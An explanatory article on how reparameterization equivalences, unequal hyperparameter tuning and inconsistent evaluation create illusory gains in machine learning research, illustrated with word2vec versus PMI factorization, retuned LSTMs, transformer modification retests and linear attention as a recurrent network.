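# Reparameterization equivalences and illusory progress in machine learning methods research

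## How a method is shown to be better, and three ways the showing can fail

A typical paper in machine learning methods research introduces a new architecture (the layout of a model's computations), a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model during training) or some other change to how models are built or trained, and reports a higher score than existing methods achieve. Many of these gains are real. Others shrink or disappear when re-examined, because the new method is the old one written in different variables, because researchers tuned it more thoroughly than the method they compared it with, or because they measured the two differently. Writing the same model or algorithm in different variables is called reparameterization, and it changes what the model's settings mean without changing what the model can do.

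### Training, tuning and testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, which researchers arrange in matrices. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step a program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

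W_new = W_old − η · dL/dW

W is the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Adam and AdamW, two widely used optimizers, also divide each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a value chosen before training rather than learned during it. Other hyperparameters include the number of training steps and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A bad choice can make a good method perform badly, so researchers try several settings and keep the best. The number of settings they try is the tuning budget.

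To keep the comparison fair, researchers fit the weights on a training set, choose hyperparameters on a validation set, and report the score on a separate test set that should play no part in either step. They compare this score with those of one or more baselines, the existing methods that the new one is supposed to beat. Careful authors add ablations, in which they remove or replace one component to see how much of the result depends on it.

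In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues describe the reasoning as a chain from an idea to a trained model, a test score, an improvement over earlier methods and, finally, hoped-for progress on real applications. Their 2021 review of 107 survey papers found the same breaks in the chain in computer vision, language processing, reinforcement learning and several other areas. A higher score shows that an idea is better only if nothing except the idea differs between the two runs being compared.

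### The old method in other variables

Suppose a paper proposes to write a weight matrix as W = U + bV, where U is a fixed matrix and b a fixed number such as 0.1, and to train only V. Every W that the old method could reach is still within reach, since V can always take the value (W − U)/b. What changes is the size of the training steps. Moving V by a small amount moves W by b times that amount, so the chain rule of calculus gives

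dL/dV = b · dL/dW

A gradient step on V with learning rate η is therefore V_new = V_old − ηb · dL/dW. Putting this back into W = U + bV gives

W_new = U + bV_old − ηb² · dL/dW = W_old − (b²η) · dL/dW

This is ordinary gradient descent on W with the learning rate multiplied by b². Both versions produce the same W after a step, so their next gradients are also the same, and W remains identical in both throughout training. With b = 0.1, the new method is the old one with the learning rate divided by 100.

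*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (He and Hofmann, 2023) gives this derivation and extends it to AdamW. AdamW divides by gradient size, which cancels one factor of b, so the learning rate shrinks by about b instead of b². The match is looser than for plain gradient descent because Adam-type optimizers add a small constant when they divide, and because weight decay on V pulls W towards U, while weight decay on W would pull it towards zero.

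A network with a single weight w and a loss of 15w² shows how this can pass for progress. The gradient is 30w, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each step turns w into w − 3w = −2w, which doubles the weight's size and makes training diverge. If we instead write w as ½v and train v at the same learning rate, each step turns w into w/4, and the loss falls quickly to its minimum at zero. The baseline takes exactly the same steps at a learning rate of 0.025, but someone who compared the two only at 0.1 would report a method that works where the baseline fails.

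The comparison goes wrong because the nominal learning rate, the number in the configuration file, differs from the effective learning rate, which is how far a step changes what the network computes. The two can also differ in less obvious ways, notably in scale-invariant networks, where multiplying a set of weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged.

An equivalence can still be a contribution. Standard transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Earlier versions without them trained much more slowly. Skip connections reduce the relative weight of the rest of the layer, which, by the derivation above, resembles lowering the learning rate there. To speed up training without skip connections, He and Hofmann wrote two groups of matrices in the attention layers (which move information between words)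 in the form U + bV and made b small. This recovered much of the lost speed. Lowering the learning rate of those matrices directly also improved training speed, as expected from the equivalence.

They then set U to the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, and let training adjust the balance between U and V. In nearly every layer the contribution of V fell towards zero, so they removed almost all of these matrices. After some further changes, their simplified transformers matched the standard design's progress per training step with 15% fewer parameters and 16% higher throughput. However, the same removal slightly hurt a standard transformer that kept its skip connections. The algebra still helped to explain why one component mattered and to identify others that did not, so an equivalence undercuts only the claim that the new form is better in itself.

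### Unequal tuning budgets

Suppose two methods are identical except in name. Across hyperparameter settings, their scores follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one point. Researchers try 50 settings for the one they call new and 5 for the one they call the baseline, then report the best score for each.

A University of Washington table puts the best of 5 draws from a bell curve 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, on average. For 50 draws, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected distance of 4.498 standard deviations between the highest and the lowest. Because the curve is symmetric, the highest lies half that distance, about 2.25, above the mean. The "new" method, with 50 draws to the baseline's 5, therefore wins by 1.1 points on average. Returns to tuning fall off quickly. Five more settings for the baseline would close about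 a third of the gap, while doubling the larger budget to 100 would add only a quarter of a point.

The meaning of the gap depends on why the scores vary. If some settings are better than others, the winning configuration will do well again on fresh data, and the gain is due to the search. If the scores vary by chance, both methods will on average score the same in a fresh run.

As a remedy, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that researchers report the expected best validation score as a function of the budget. If a fraction F(v) of single trials score v or less, then the chance that all of n independent trials score v or less is F(v)ⁿ. This gives the distribution of the best score, and so its average. Suppose three trials scored 70, 72 and 74. For a budget of two trials, the estimated chances that the best score is 70, 72 or 74 are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the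 expected best is 72.9. For a budget of one, the expected best is the mean, 72. The calculation uses scores from a random search the researchers have already run, so it needs no extra training.

Dodge and colleagues found that which method performed better depended on the budget. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did with larger budgets. They also revisited a published finding that ELMo, a pretrained language model, works better when kept fixed than when trained further on the task. In their set-up, this held for budgets between about six hours and a day. At ten days the ranking reversed, and under two hours an older kind of word representation that takes less compute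 beat both.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased version. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials and found that whether one classifier ever overtook the other depended on the sample. Changing the sample mattered much more than switching between the biased and unbiased formulas, so they put confidence bands around the whole curve. Some gains are still clear with these bands. With 48 trials each, the language model DeBERTaV3 beat its predecessor DeBERTa at every budget, and the bands did not overlap.

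### Unequal evaluations

Even when two methods are tuned equally, their scores may not be comparable. Liao and colleagues cite BLEU, a standard machine translation score that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Choices that papers often don't report, such as whether to lowercase the text first, can together change the score by as much as 1.8 points, while the gap between first and second place on one translation dataset was only 0.14 points.

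Differences in code and flaws in data can also distort comparisons. On a simulated running task, the best public implementation of one reinforcement learning algorithm earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, while another implementation earned 500. In CIFAR-100, a popular set of labelled images, 10% of the test images have duplicates in the training set, and removing the duplicates lowers measured performance by up to 14% in relative terms. Comparisons that use language models also need to keep the wording of the prompt constant.

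Researchers also differ in which version of a model they report. Some report the model at the end of training, while others save copies during training and report whichever scored highest. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found the second practice in widely used code, including the official example for the PyTorch software library, which keeps the copy that scores best on the same data that researchers commonly use for the final score. Results also depend on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. Fregonara and colleagues cite a sweep of up to 10,000 seeds in which unusually good and unusually bad ones were easy to find, so researchers who run each method only once cannot tell a small gain from a lucky seed.

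Their own experiment tested how much harm comes from choosing hyperparameters on the test set, a well-known flaw. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks and picked the best hyperparameters once on the validation set and once on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set. A model tuned on the test set still has an edge over a rival tuned on validation data. A flaw that affects both methods can therefore be fairly harmless to a comparison, while a smaller flaw that affects only one may decide the result.

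### Reproducible, and still wrong

A result with any of these failures can still be reproduced. A second team that runs the same code, and again tries 50 settings for one method and 5 for the other, should find much the same gap. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues) distinguishes between reproducing a result with the same code and data, replicating it with a new implementation, and testing whether the method works on new problems, which it calls robustness. A false gain can pass the first two checks. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point, that a result may be strictly reproducible yet meaningless because the experiment was wrong from the start. Exposing a false gain takes a re-evaluation, a study that reruns published methods and their baselines under one protocol. Some re-evaluations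 have covered whole fields, such as recommender systems.

In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues noticed that papers on document search kept beating the same weak baselines, so years of reported improvements added up to little. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) retells that episode and describes the same habit in deep learning, where researchers credited changes in architecture for gains that came from tuning, or bundled several changes together without ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt offered explanations that they labelled speculative. They suggested that strong results had made people complacent, and that the field had grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers. They also suspected that newer reviewers were more likely to demand a novel architecture, and that press coverage and investors' money added to the pressure.

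D. Sculley, Ali Rahimi and colleagues made a related criticism the same year. According to Quartz's *Google's engineers say that "magic spells" are ruining AI research*, they argued that knowledge had come second to "wins", meaning beating benchmarks.

Lipton and Steinhardt also give the case against stricter standards. The 2012 paper that started the deep learning boom in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary. But its gains were so large, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for a cleaner paper might not have been worth it. They accepted this argument for cases like that one, but thought that in many others the missing checks would take only a few extra days. *Position* (2025) argues that reviewers have too little incentive to catch such errors before publication and that critics have no official place to correct them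 afterwards. It proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine learning conferences as a remedy.

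## Word embeddings: a neural method that factorized a familiar matrix

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word, with similar lists for words that have similar meanings. In 2013, a small neural method for producing embeddings, word2vec, appeared to beat counting-based methods developed over decades. Within two years, other researchers showed that word2vec was approximating a matrix the older methods already used, and that most of its lead came from settings those methods could also use.

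### Counting words

Both approaches rely on the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. In the count-based approach, a program moves a window over a large collection of text, for example two words to either side, and counts how often each word w appears near each context word c. The counts fill a matrix with a row for every word and a column for every context. Raw counts work badly because nearly every word appears near "the", so researchers replace each count with the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares it with what chance would produce:

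PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ]

Here n(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, n(w) and n(c) are the totals for the word and the context, and N is the number of pairs in the text. Suppose a text has 10,000 pairs. "Coffee" is the word in 200 of them, "cup" is the context in 100, and the two occur together in 20. By chance, they would occur together in 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 pairs, so the PMI is log(20 / 2) = log 10, or 2.30.

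A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity. The usual fix is to set all negative values to zero, which gives positive PMI (PPMI). Each row is then a very long vector, mostly zeros. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique, can shorten each row to a few hundred numbers. It finds the product of smaller matrices that approximates the full matrix with the least squared error over all cells.

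### word2vec and the case for prediction

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described the version of word2vec that became standard, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS). Every word has two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a context, and both start out random. For each pair in the text, the program also draws k random contexts, the negative samples. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

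log σ(w·c) + k · E[log σ(−w·c′)]

where w·c is the dot product of the two vectors, c′ is a random context, E is the average over such contexts, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. In effect, the program learns to tell real pairs from random ones.

An optimized version could train on more than 100 billion words a day on a single machine. The vectors also supported a kind of arithmetic, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" came out closest to "Paris". In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) worked through the objective but wrote that they didn't "really know" why it gives good word vectors.

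Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, then compared 36 count-based models with 48 word2vec models, all built from the same 2.8 billion words. The researchers were experienced users of count-based methods and admitted hoping that the excitement about prediction was hype. But with the best settings for each test, the word2vec models equalled or beat the count-based ones on every test. The word2vec models answered 91% of a set of synonym questions correctly, against 76% for the count-based models, and 68% of analogy questions, against 49%. The researchers had tried a similar number of settings for each type of model, so the tuning looked fair.

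### The matrix behind word2vec

Later that year, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which values the dot products approach during training. Write x for the dot product of one particular word and context, and collect every term of the objective that contains it. The pair occurs n(w, c) times in the text, and each occurrence contributes log σ(x). The word also occurs n(w) times in all, with k negative samples each time, and a fraction n(c)/N of those samples will be this context. The total is

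ℓ(x) = n(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · n(w) · n(c)/N · log σ(−x)

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and the derivative of log σ(−x) is −σ(x). At the maximum the derivative of ℓ is zero, so

n(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · n(w) · n(c)/N · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives

eˣ = n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) · 1/k

and, taking logs,

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

For "coffee" and "cup" with k = 5, the target is log 10 − log 5 = log 2, or 0.69. The same number can be calculated from the training data. The pair appears 20 times as a real example and about 10 times as a negative one, so the odds that it is real are 2 to 1, and the log of those odds is log 2.

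If the word vectors are the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors are the rows of C, their dot products form the matrix WCᵀ. SGNS therefore factorizes the PMI matrix, shifted by a constant, and SVD can also factorize a PMI matrix. Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks had introduced PMI to language processing in 1990.

### What changes with fewer dimensions

The derivation assumes that each dot product can vary independently of the others. Chanpuriya and Musco (2020), in *InfiniteWalk*, note that the proof needs at least as many dimensions as there are words, although later work by Li and colleagues relaxed its assumptions. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. With 500 dimensions, the two sets of vectors contain about 190 million numbers to fit a matrix of 36 billion cells. Most cells must therefore be wrong, and the two methods differ in how heavily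 they penalize each error.

SVD gives every cell equal weight. *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA* (Landgraf and Bellay, 2017) derives the weights for SGNS and shows that its version of the equivalence holds for any number of dimensions. A cell's weight is n(w, c) + k · n(w) · n(c)/N, the number of times the pair is used in training as either a real or a negative example. In the example above, this is 20 + 10 = 30. Suppose a rare word occurs in only 10 pairs, one of them with "cup". Its PMI with "cup" is also log 10, but its weight is only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. SGNS therefore penalizes an error in that cell much less, while SVD treats the two cells alike. This is probably an advantage for SGNS, because a PMI based on a single occurrence is unreliable.

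Levy and Goldberg measured how far each method was from the best possible value of the SGNS objective. With one negative sample and 1,000 dimensions, SGNS was 7% away and SVD 24%. With 15 negative samples, the gaps were 6% and 265%. Getting closer to the optimum evidently did not guarantee more useful vectors, since SVD did slightly better on both of their word similarity tests. On one of them, its correlation with human ratings was 0.691, against 0.666 for SGNS. SGNS did much better on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", getting 63% correct against 45% for SVD.

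One NeurIPS reviewer of *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* objected that the benefit of a large k might have nothing to do with the shift by log k, because more negative samples also give a better estimate of the average in the objective. Levy and Goldberg replied that making several passes over the text with k kept at 1 had a negligible effect compared with changing k. In later work they accepted that a larger k both improves the estimate and increases the shift.

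Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) studied what training produces when the word vectors have few dimensions. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, they replaced the word2vec loss with a close approximation and solved for both the course of training and the final vectors. Models trained with the approximation performed much like word2vec.

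### The settings that came with word2vec

If the two approaches aim at nearly the same matrix, why did word2vec win by so much? In 2015 Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, found much of the answer in design choices that came packaged with the algorithm. The original papers mentioned some of these only in passing, and some papers left out others that were in the code. Most of them could be moved to the count-based methods:

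- **Window size.** For each word, word2vec picks a window size at random up to a maximum, so nearby words count more than distant ones. The same sampling works when collecting counts.
- **Subsampling.** word2vec drops a word that makes up a fraction f of the text with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is usually 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text disappears 97% of the time. The program does this before forming the windows, so they reach further. This step, too, can come before counting.
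- **Context smoothing.** word2vec draws negative samples in proportion to n(c)^0.75 instead of n(c). The count-based version uses the same smoothed frequencies in the PMI formula. If one context occurs 10,000 times and another 16 times, the ratio between them falls from 625 to 125, which lowers the PMI of pairs with the rare context. PMI is known to overrate such pairs.
- **The shift.** Subtracting log k from the PMI before setting negative values to zero imitates the effect of k negative samples.

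They also tried adding each word's context vector to its word vector, an idea from GloVe, a rival method from 2014. For SVD, they varied how strongly each dimension is scaled by its singular value. The textbook version, which keeps the full scaling, scored worse on word similarity, averaging 0.551 against 0.612 with no scaling.

Levy and colleagues trained 672 sets of vectors on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and tested them on six similarity datasets and two sets of analogies. The table gives their results with a two-word window. The similarity rows show the correlation with human ratings, averaged over the six datasets, and the analogy rows show the share of correct answers. For the tuned rows, they chose settings on one half of each dataset and tested on the other.

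| Test and settings | PPMI | SVD | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, extras off | 0.553 | 0.612 | 0.585 |
| Similarity, word2vec defaults | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.608 |
| Similarity, tuned | 0.611 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Google analogies, extras off | 0.650 | 0.498 | 0.552 |
| Google analogies, word2vec defaults | 0.629 | 0.587 | 0.625 |
| Google analogies, tuned | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.689 |
| MSR analogies, extras off | 0.439 | 0.412 | 0.592 |
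| MSR analogies, word2vec defaults | 0.413 | 0.457 | 0.546 |
| MSR analogies, tuned | 0.535 | 0.468 | 0.644 |

SGNS at its defaults leads plain PPMI by 5.5 points on similarity, but the lead disappears when both methods use the same defaults. This matched comparison is stronger evidence than the tuned rows, because the tuning search was uneven. Levy and colleagues tried 432 combinations of settings for SVD, which had more settings to vary, compared with 144 for SGNS and 72 for PPMI.

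They explained the result of Baroni and colleagues in the same way. The count-based models in that comparison used neither smoothing nor the shift, and their SVD used the textbook scaling. Baroni and colleagues tried a similar number of settings for each type of model, but the comparison was still unfair because they did not try the settings that would have helped the count-based models. They had warned that untested options might improve the count-based scores somewhat.

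Baroni and colleagues, however, had used CBOW, the other algorithm in word2vec, which predicts a word from the sum of its context vectors. Levy and Goldberg's derivation does not cover CBOW, and Freyaldenhoven (2026) notes in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* that CBOW generally has no such closed-form target. The equivalence alone therefore could not overturn the 2014 result, but the re-evaluation could, because CBOW at word2vec's defaults averaged 0.615 on similarity, between PPMI and SVD.

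The results also depended on how analogies were scored. The original method adds and subtracts similarities, while a later one multiplies and divides them. On the Google set, tuned SGNS led tuned PPMI by 12 points with the first method and by about 1 point with the second, which the table uses.

GloVe's reported advantage over SGNS also disappeared when Levy and colleagues trained both on the same text and let the settings vary. SGNS scored higher on all eight datasets, though by only 0.2 points on the Google analogies. GloVe fits w·c plus a learned offset for each word and each context to log n(w, c). If the offsets equal log n(w) and log n(c), the dot product is the PMI minus log N, so GloVe too is close to factorizing a PMI matrix.

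### What remained of the advantage

SGNS kept a clear lead on the MSR analogies, which test only grammatical relations. Even after tuning, PPMI was 11 points behind and SVD 18. Levy and colleagues suggested that these questions depend on common words such as "the" and "had", to which SGNS gives more weight, or on negative associations, which PPMI discards. They tested neither explanation. An earlier paper by Levy and Goldberg found PPMI about equal to SGNS on these questions, but it gave PPMI contexts that recorded each word's position and SGNS contexts that did not. In a 2015 talk, *word embeddings what, how and whither*, Goldberg called analogies an artificial and useless task and asked people to stop evaluating on them.

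SGNS's practical advantages were more secure. It was the fastest method to train and used by far the least memory and disk space. On a 10.5-billion-word corpus, it took about half a day per setting, while GloVe took several days and the count-based methods needed too much memory to run efficiently. But on three of the six similarity datasets, searching the full range of settings on the original text helped more than using seven times as much text with a narrower search.

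SGNS also rarely performed very badly, whatever its settings, and Levy and colleagues recommended it as a robust baseline. Baroni and colleagues had earlier found CBOW similarly robust. On one similarity test, their worst word2vec model reached a correlation of 0.60, while their worst count-based model, which used a weighting other than PMI, fell to 0.16. This robustness helps users who have no time to tune, even if careful tuning removes most of the advantage.

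The equivalence led to better methods outside word embeddings. DeepWalk applies SGNS to networks, such as social networks, by treating random walks between their nodes as sentences. Qiu and colleagues derived the matrix that DeepWalk approximates and factorized it directly. Chanpuriya and Musco report that this improved on DeepWalk in several tasks.

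## Language model architectures: old designs retuned, new designs retested

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Researchers keep proposing new architectures for these models, but re-evaluations in 2017, 2021 and 2026 found that most of the designs they tested did no better than a standard one under the same conditions. Over the same period, the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality fell greatly, so some changes must have helped a lot.

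A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time. It keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the words so far. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the current word, then predicts the next word from the new state. In simple versions, later words soon overwrite the traces of earlier ones, so the network has trouble learning connections between distant words.

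The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory controlled by gates. The network updates each entry of the memory as c_new = f · c_old + i · g, where g is new content and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the entry barely changes, so the memory can hold information for many words.

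In the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, attention layers let each word draw directly on all earlier words instead of on a running summary. The network computes three vectors for every word: a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier word by the dot product of that word's key with the current word's query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

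### The LSTM retuned

Researchers often score language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/60 has a perplexity of 60, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

By 2017 two newer recurrent designs had overtaken the LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. One was the recurrent highway network (RHN), and the other was a cell that an automated neural architecture search (NAS) had picked from thousands of candidates. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned all three designs with the same number of parameters.

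They used Vizier, a Google program that chooses each new setting based on earlier results. It adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay, the share of parameters given to word vectors, and several kinds of dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training to reduce memorization. For one LSTM, the search took about 1,500 trials. The table compares the best published perplexities for models of 24 to 28 million parameters with the retuned results at 24 million.

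| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Retuning lowered the LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank by 10.7 points and the RHN's by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid when developing a new model. Removing one kind of dropout raised the best LSTM's perplexity from 58.3 to 64.5, a bigger change than replacing the LSTM with either rival. Settings also didn't transfer well between datasets. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of Penn Treebank, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with settings chosen on Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings chosen on WikiText-2.

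Melis and colleagues judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable, based on repeated runs with different seeds. The LSTM beat the NAS cell by at least that much on Penn Treebank, but they had tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers and the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, the scores were 59.5 and 59.7. The LSTM's lead on WikiText-2 is more reliable, since the one-layer LSTM won there by almost four points. On a third dataset, where models predict characters, the LSTM and the RHN tied, and both fell slightly short of the RHN's published score after about a tenth as much training. Melis and colleagues concluded that the three designs have very similar capacity and differ mainly in how easily they train.

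In parallel work, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reached perplexities of 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on WikiText-2 with a standard LSTM, using better regularization (dropout and similar methods) and a different optimizer. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) then improved on the tuned LSTM by letting the state and the incoming word adjust each other before the usual LSTM step, and set new records on several language modelling tasks.

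### Transformer modifications in one codebase

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer, but few reached the models in wide use. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, implemented the proposals in a single Google codebase. Their main results cover 51 variants, most of which roughly match the 223-million-parameter baseline in parameter count or computation. They pretrained each variant on web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, news summarization and answering factual questions from memory. Separately, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

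Only 15 of the 51 variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, and for four of those the difference was 0.01 or less. The clearest successes were small changes. Gated activation functions such as SwiGLU, which multiply two transformations of the same input, lowered the loss to about 1.79 without reducing speed. RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalization, lowered it to 1.821 and made training 5% faster. Both are now standard in models such as Llama. Most of the other variants that helped had more parameters, ran more slowly, or originally came from the same codebase.

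Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed, apart from using another optimizer for two groups of variants, which is nearly the reverse of what Melis and colleagues did. A fixed recipe favors the baseline if it was developed around the baseline, because the baseline has then had more tuning. Narang and colleagues replied that a useful change should work without much retuning, and that if tuning were the problem, a few more variants should have happened to do well under the fixed settings. They also tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its early loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182.

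The use of a single codebase is harder to defend. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Narang's team suggested that improvements often fail to transfer between implementations. But an experiment in one codebase can't distinguish a change that depends on its original implementation from one that never worked.

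### Retests in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise on 19 newer changes (their count of 20 includes the baseline) in models with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests. Across three runs of the baseline, this score had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Judged against that variation, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no clear difference.

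With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 62%. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only improvements of 0.9 and 0.7 points remained. One of these failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

Zhao and colleagues' main conclusion may be too pessimistic. All seven candidate improvements that completed training at the larger size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of them had been within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters. The baseline was run only once at the larger size, so an unusually weak run could have inflated all seven leads, but even the smallest lead is more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size. The strict correction reduces false positives but makes small real improvements easier to miss. Zhao and colleagues also did not tune for individual changes, and they tested a simplified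 form of HyperConnections, a method whose inventors had reported gains in a far larger model.

The choice of evaluation metric also mattered. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average test accuracy by 16 points. Ranking by loss alone would have seemed safe, because Narang and colleagues had found that loss predicted performance on their tasks fairly well.

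Other changes have held up better. The Canon layers in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) mix each word's representation with those of the few words just before it. A model with 8 billion parameters and Canon layers matched the standard transformer's final score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, after training on about 30% less text. Each model's learning rate was chosen from the same two values, so both were tuned equally, though only lightly.

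An unequal measurement can also make a new method look worse than it is. Diffusion language models fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right, and researchers believed that they needed 16 times as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) as standard models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) drew on about 1,700 trained models. Calculating the diffusion models' likelihood exactly reduced the gap to 12.8 times. Changing the design to write in blocks of 32 words or word pieces reduced it to 7.8 times, and blocks of four reduced it to 3.0 times. Part of the gain from smaller blocks comes from moving closer to the standard method, because a model with blocks of one writes from left to right.

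### Attention as a recurrent update

These comparisons treat transformers and recurrent networks as rivals. In 2020, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues showed in *Transformers are RNNs* that a transformer becomes a recurrent network with one change to its attention. They stated the equivalence in the title and used it to make transformers faster.

Write q, k and v for a word's query, key and value. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, softmax attention gives word t the output

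o_t = Σ exp(k_i·q_t) v_i / Σ exp(k_i·q_t)

where both sums run over words 1 to t. Now drop the exponential and the division:

o_t = Σ (k_i·q_t) v_i = Σ v_i (k_iᵀ q_t) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

The last step works because the query is the same in every term. Each v_i k_iᵀ is a matrix that contains every entry of v_i multiplied by every entry of k_i. If S_t is the sum of these matrices up to word t, then

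S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output o_t = S_t q_t

This is a recurrent network whose state is a matrix. Take two words with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (1, 1) and values v₁ = (3, 1) and v₂ = (0, 2), and let the second word's query be q₂ = (2, 1). In the attention form, the scores are k₁·q₂ = 2 and k₂·q₂ = 3, so the output is 2 · (3, 1) + 3 · (0, 2) = (6, 8). In the recurrent form, with matrices written row by row,

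S₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ = [3 0; 1 0]

S₂ = S₁ + v₂k₂ᵀ = [3 0; 1 0] + [0 0; 2 2] = [3 0; 3 2]

S₂q₂ = (3·2 + 0·1, 3·2 + 2·1) = (6, 8)

The recurrent form processes each new word without revisiting earlier ones, and its state stays the same size however long the text becomes. A program can therefore train the model in the attention form, processing all the words in a text at once, and generate text in the recurrent form with the same amount of computation for each word. Katharopoulos and colleagues kept a version of the division that normalizes the attention weights by making query and key entries positive and storing a running sum of the keys. On very long sequences, their models generated output up to 4,000 times faster than standard transformers, with similar quality on images and speech.

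Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, extended the equivalence to state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes the Mamba architecture. A state-space model updates its state by h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t and produces the output C_tᵀ h_t. If A_t multiplies the whole state by a single number a_t between 0 and 1, then C, B and x correspond to the query, key and value, and the matrix state follows

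S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

In the attention form, word i's score is multiplied by all the a's from word i + 1 to word t, so older words count less. With a₂ = 0.5 in the example, the first word's score drops from 2 to 1 and the output becomes (3, 7), the same as in the recurrent form. Setting every a_t to 1 gives linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

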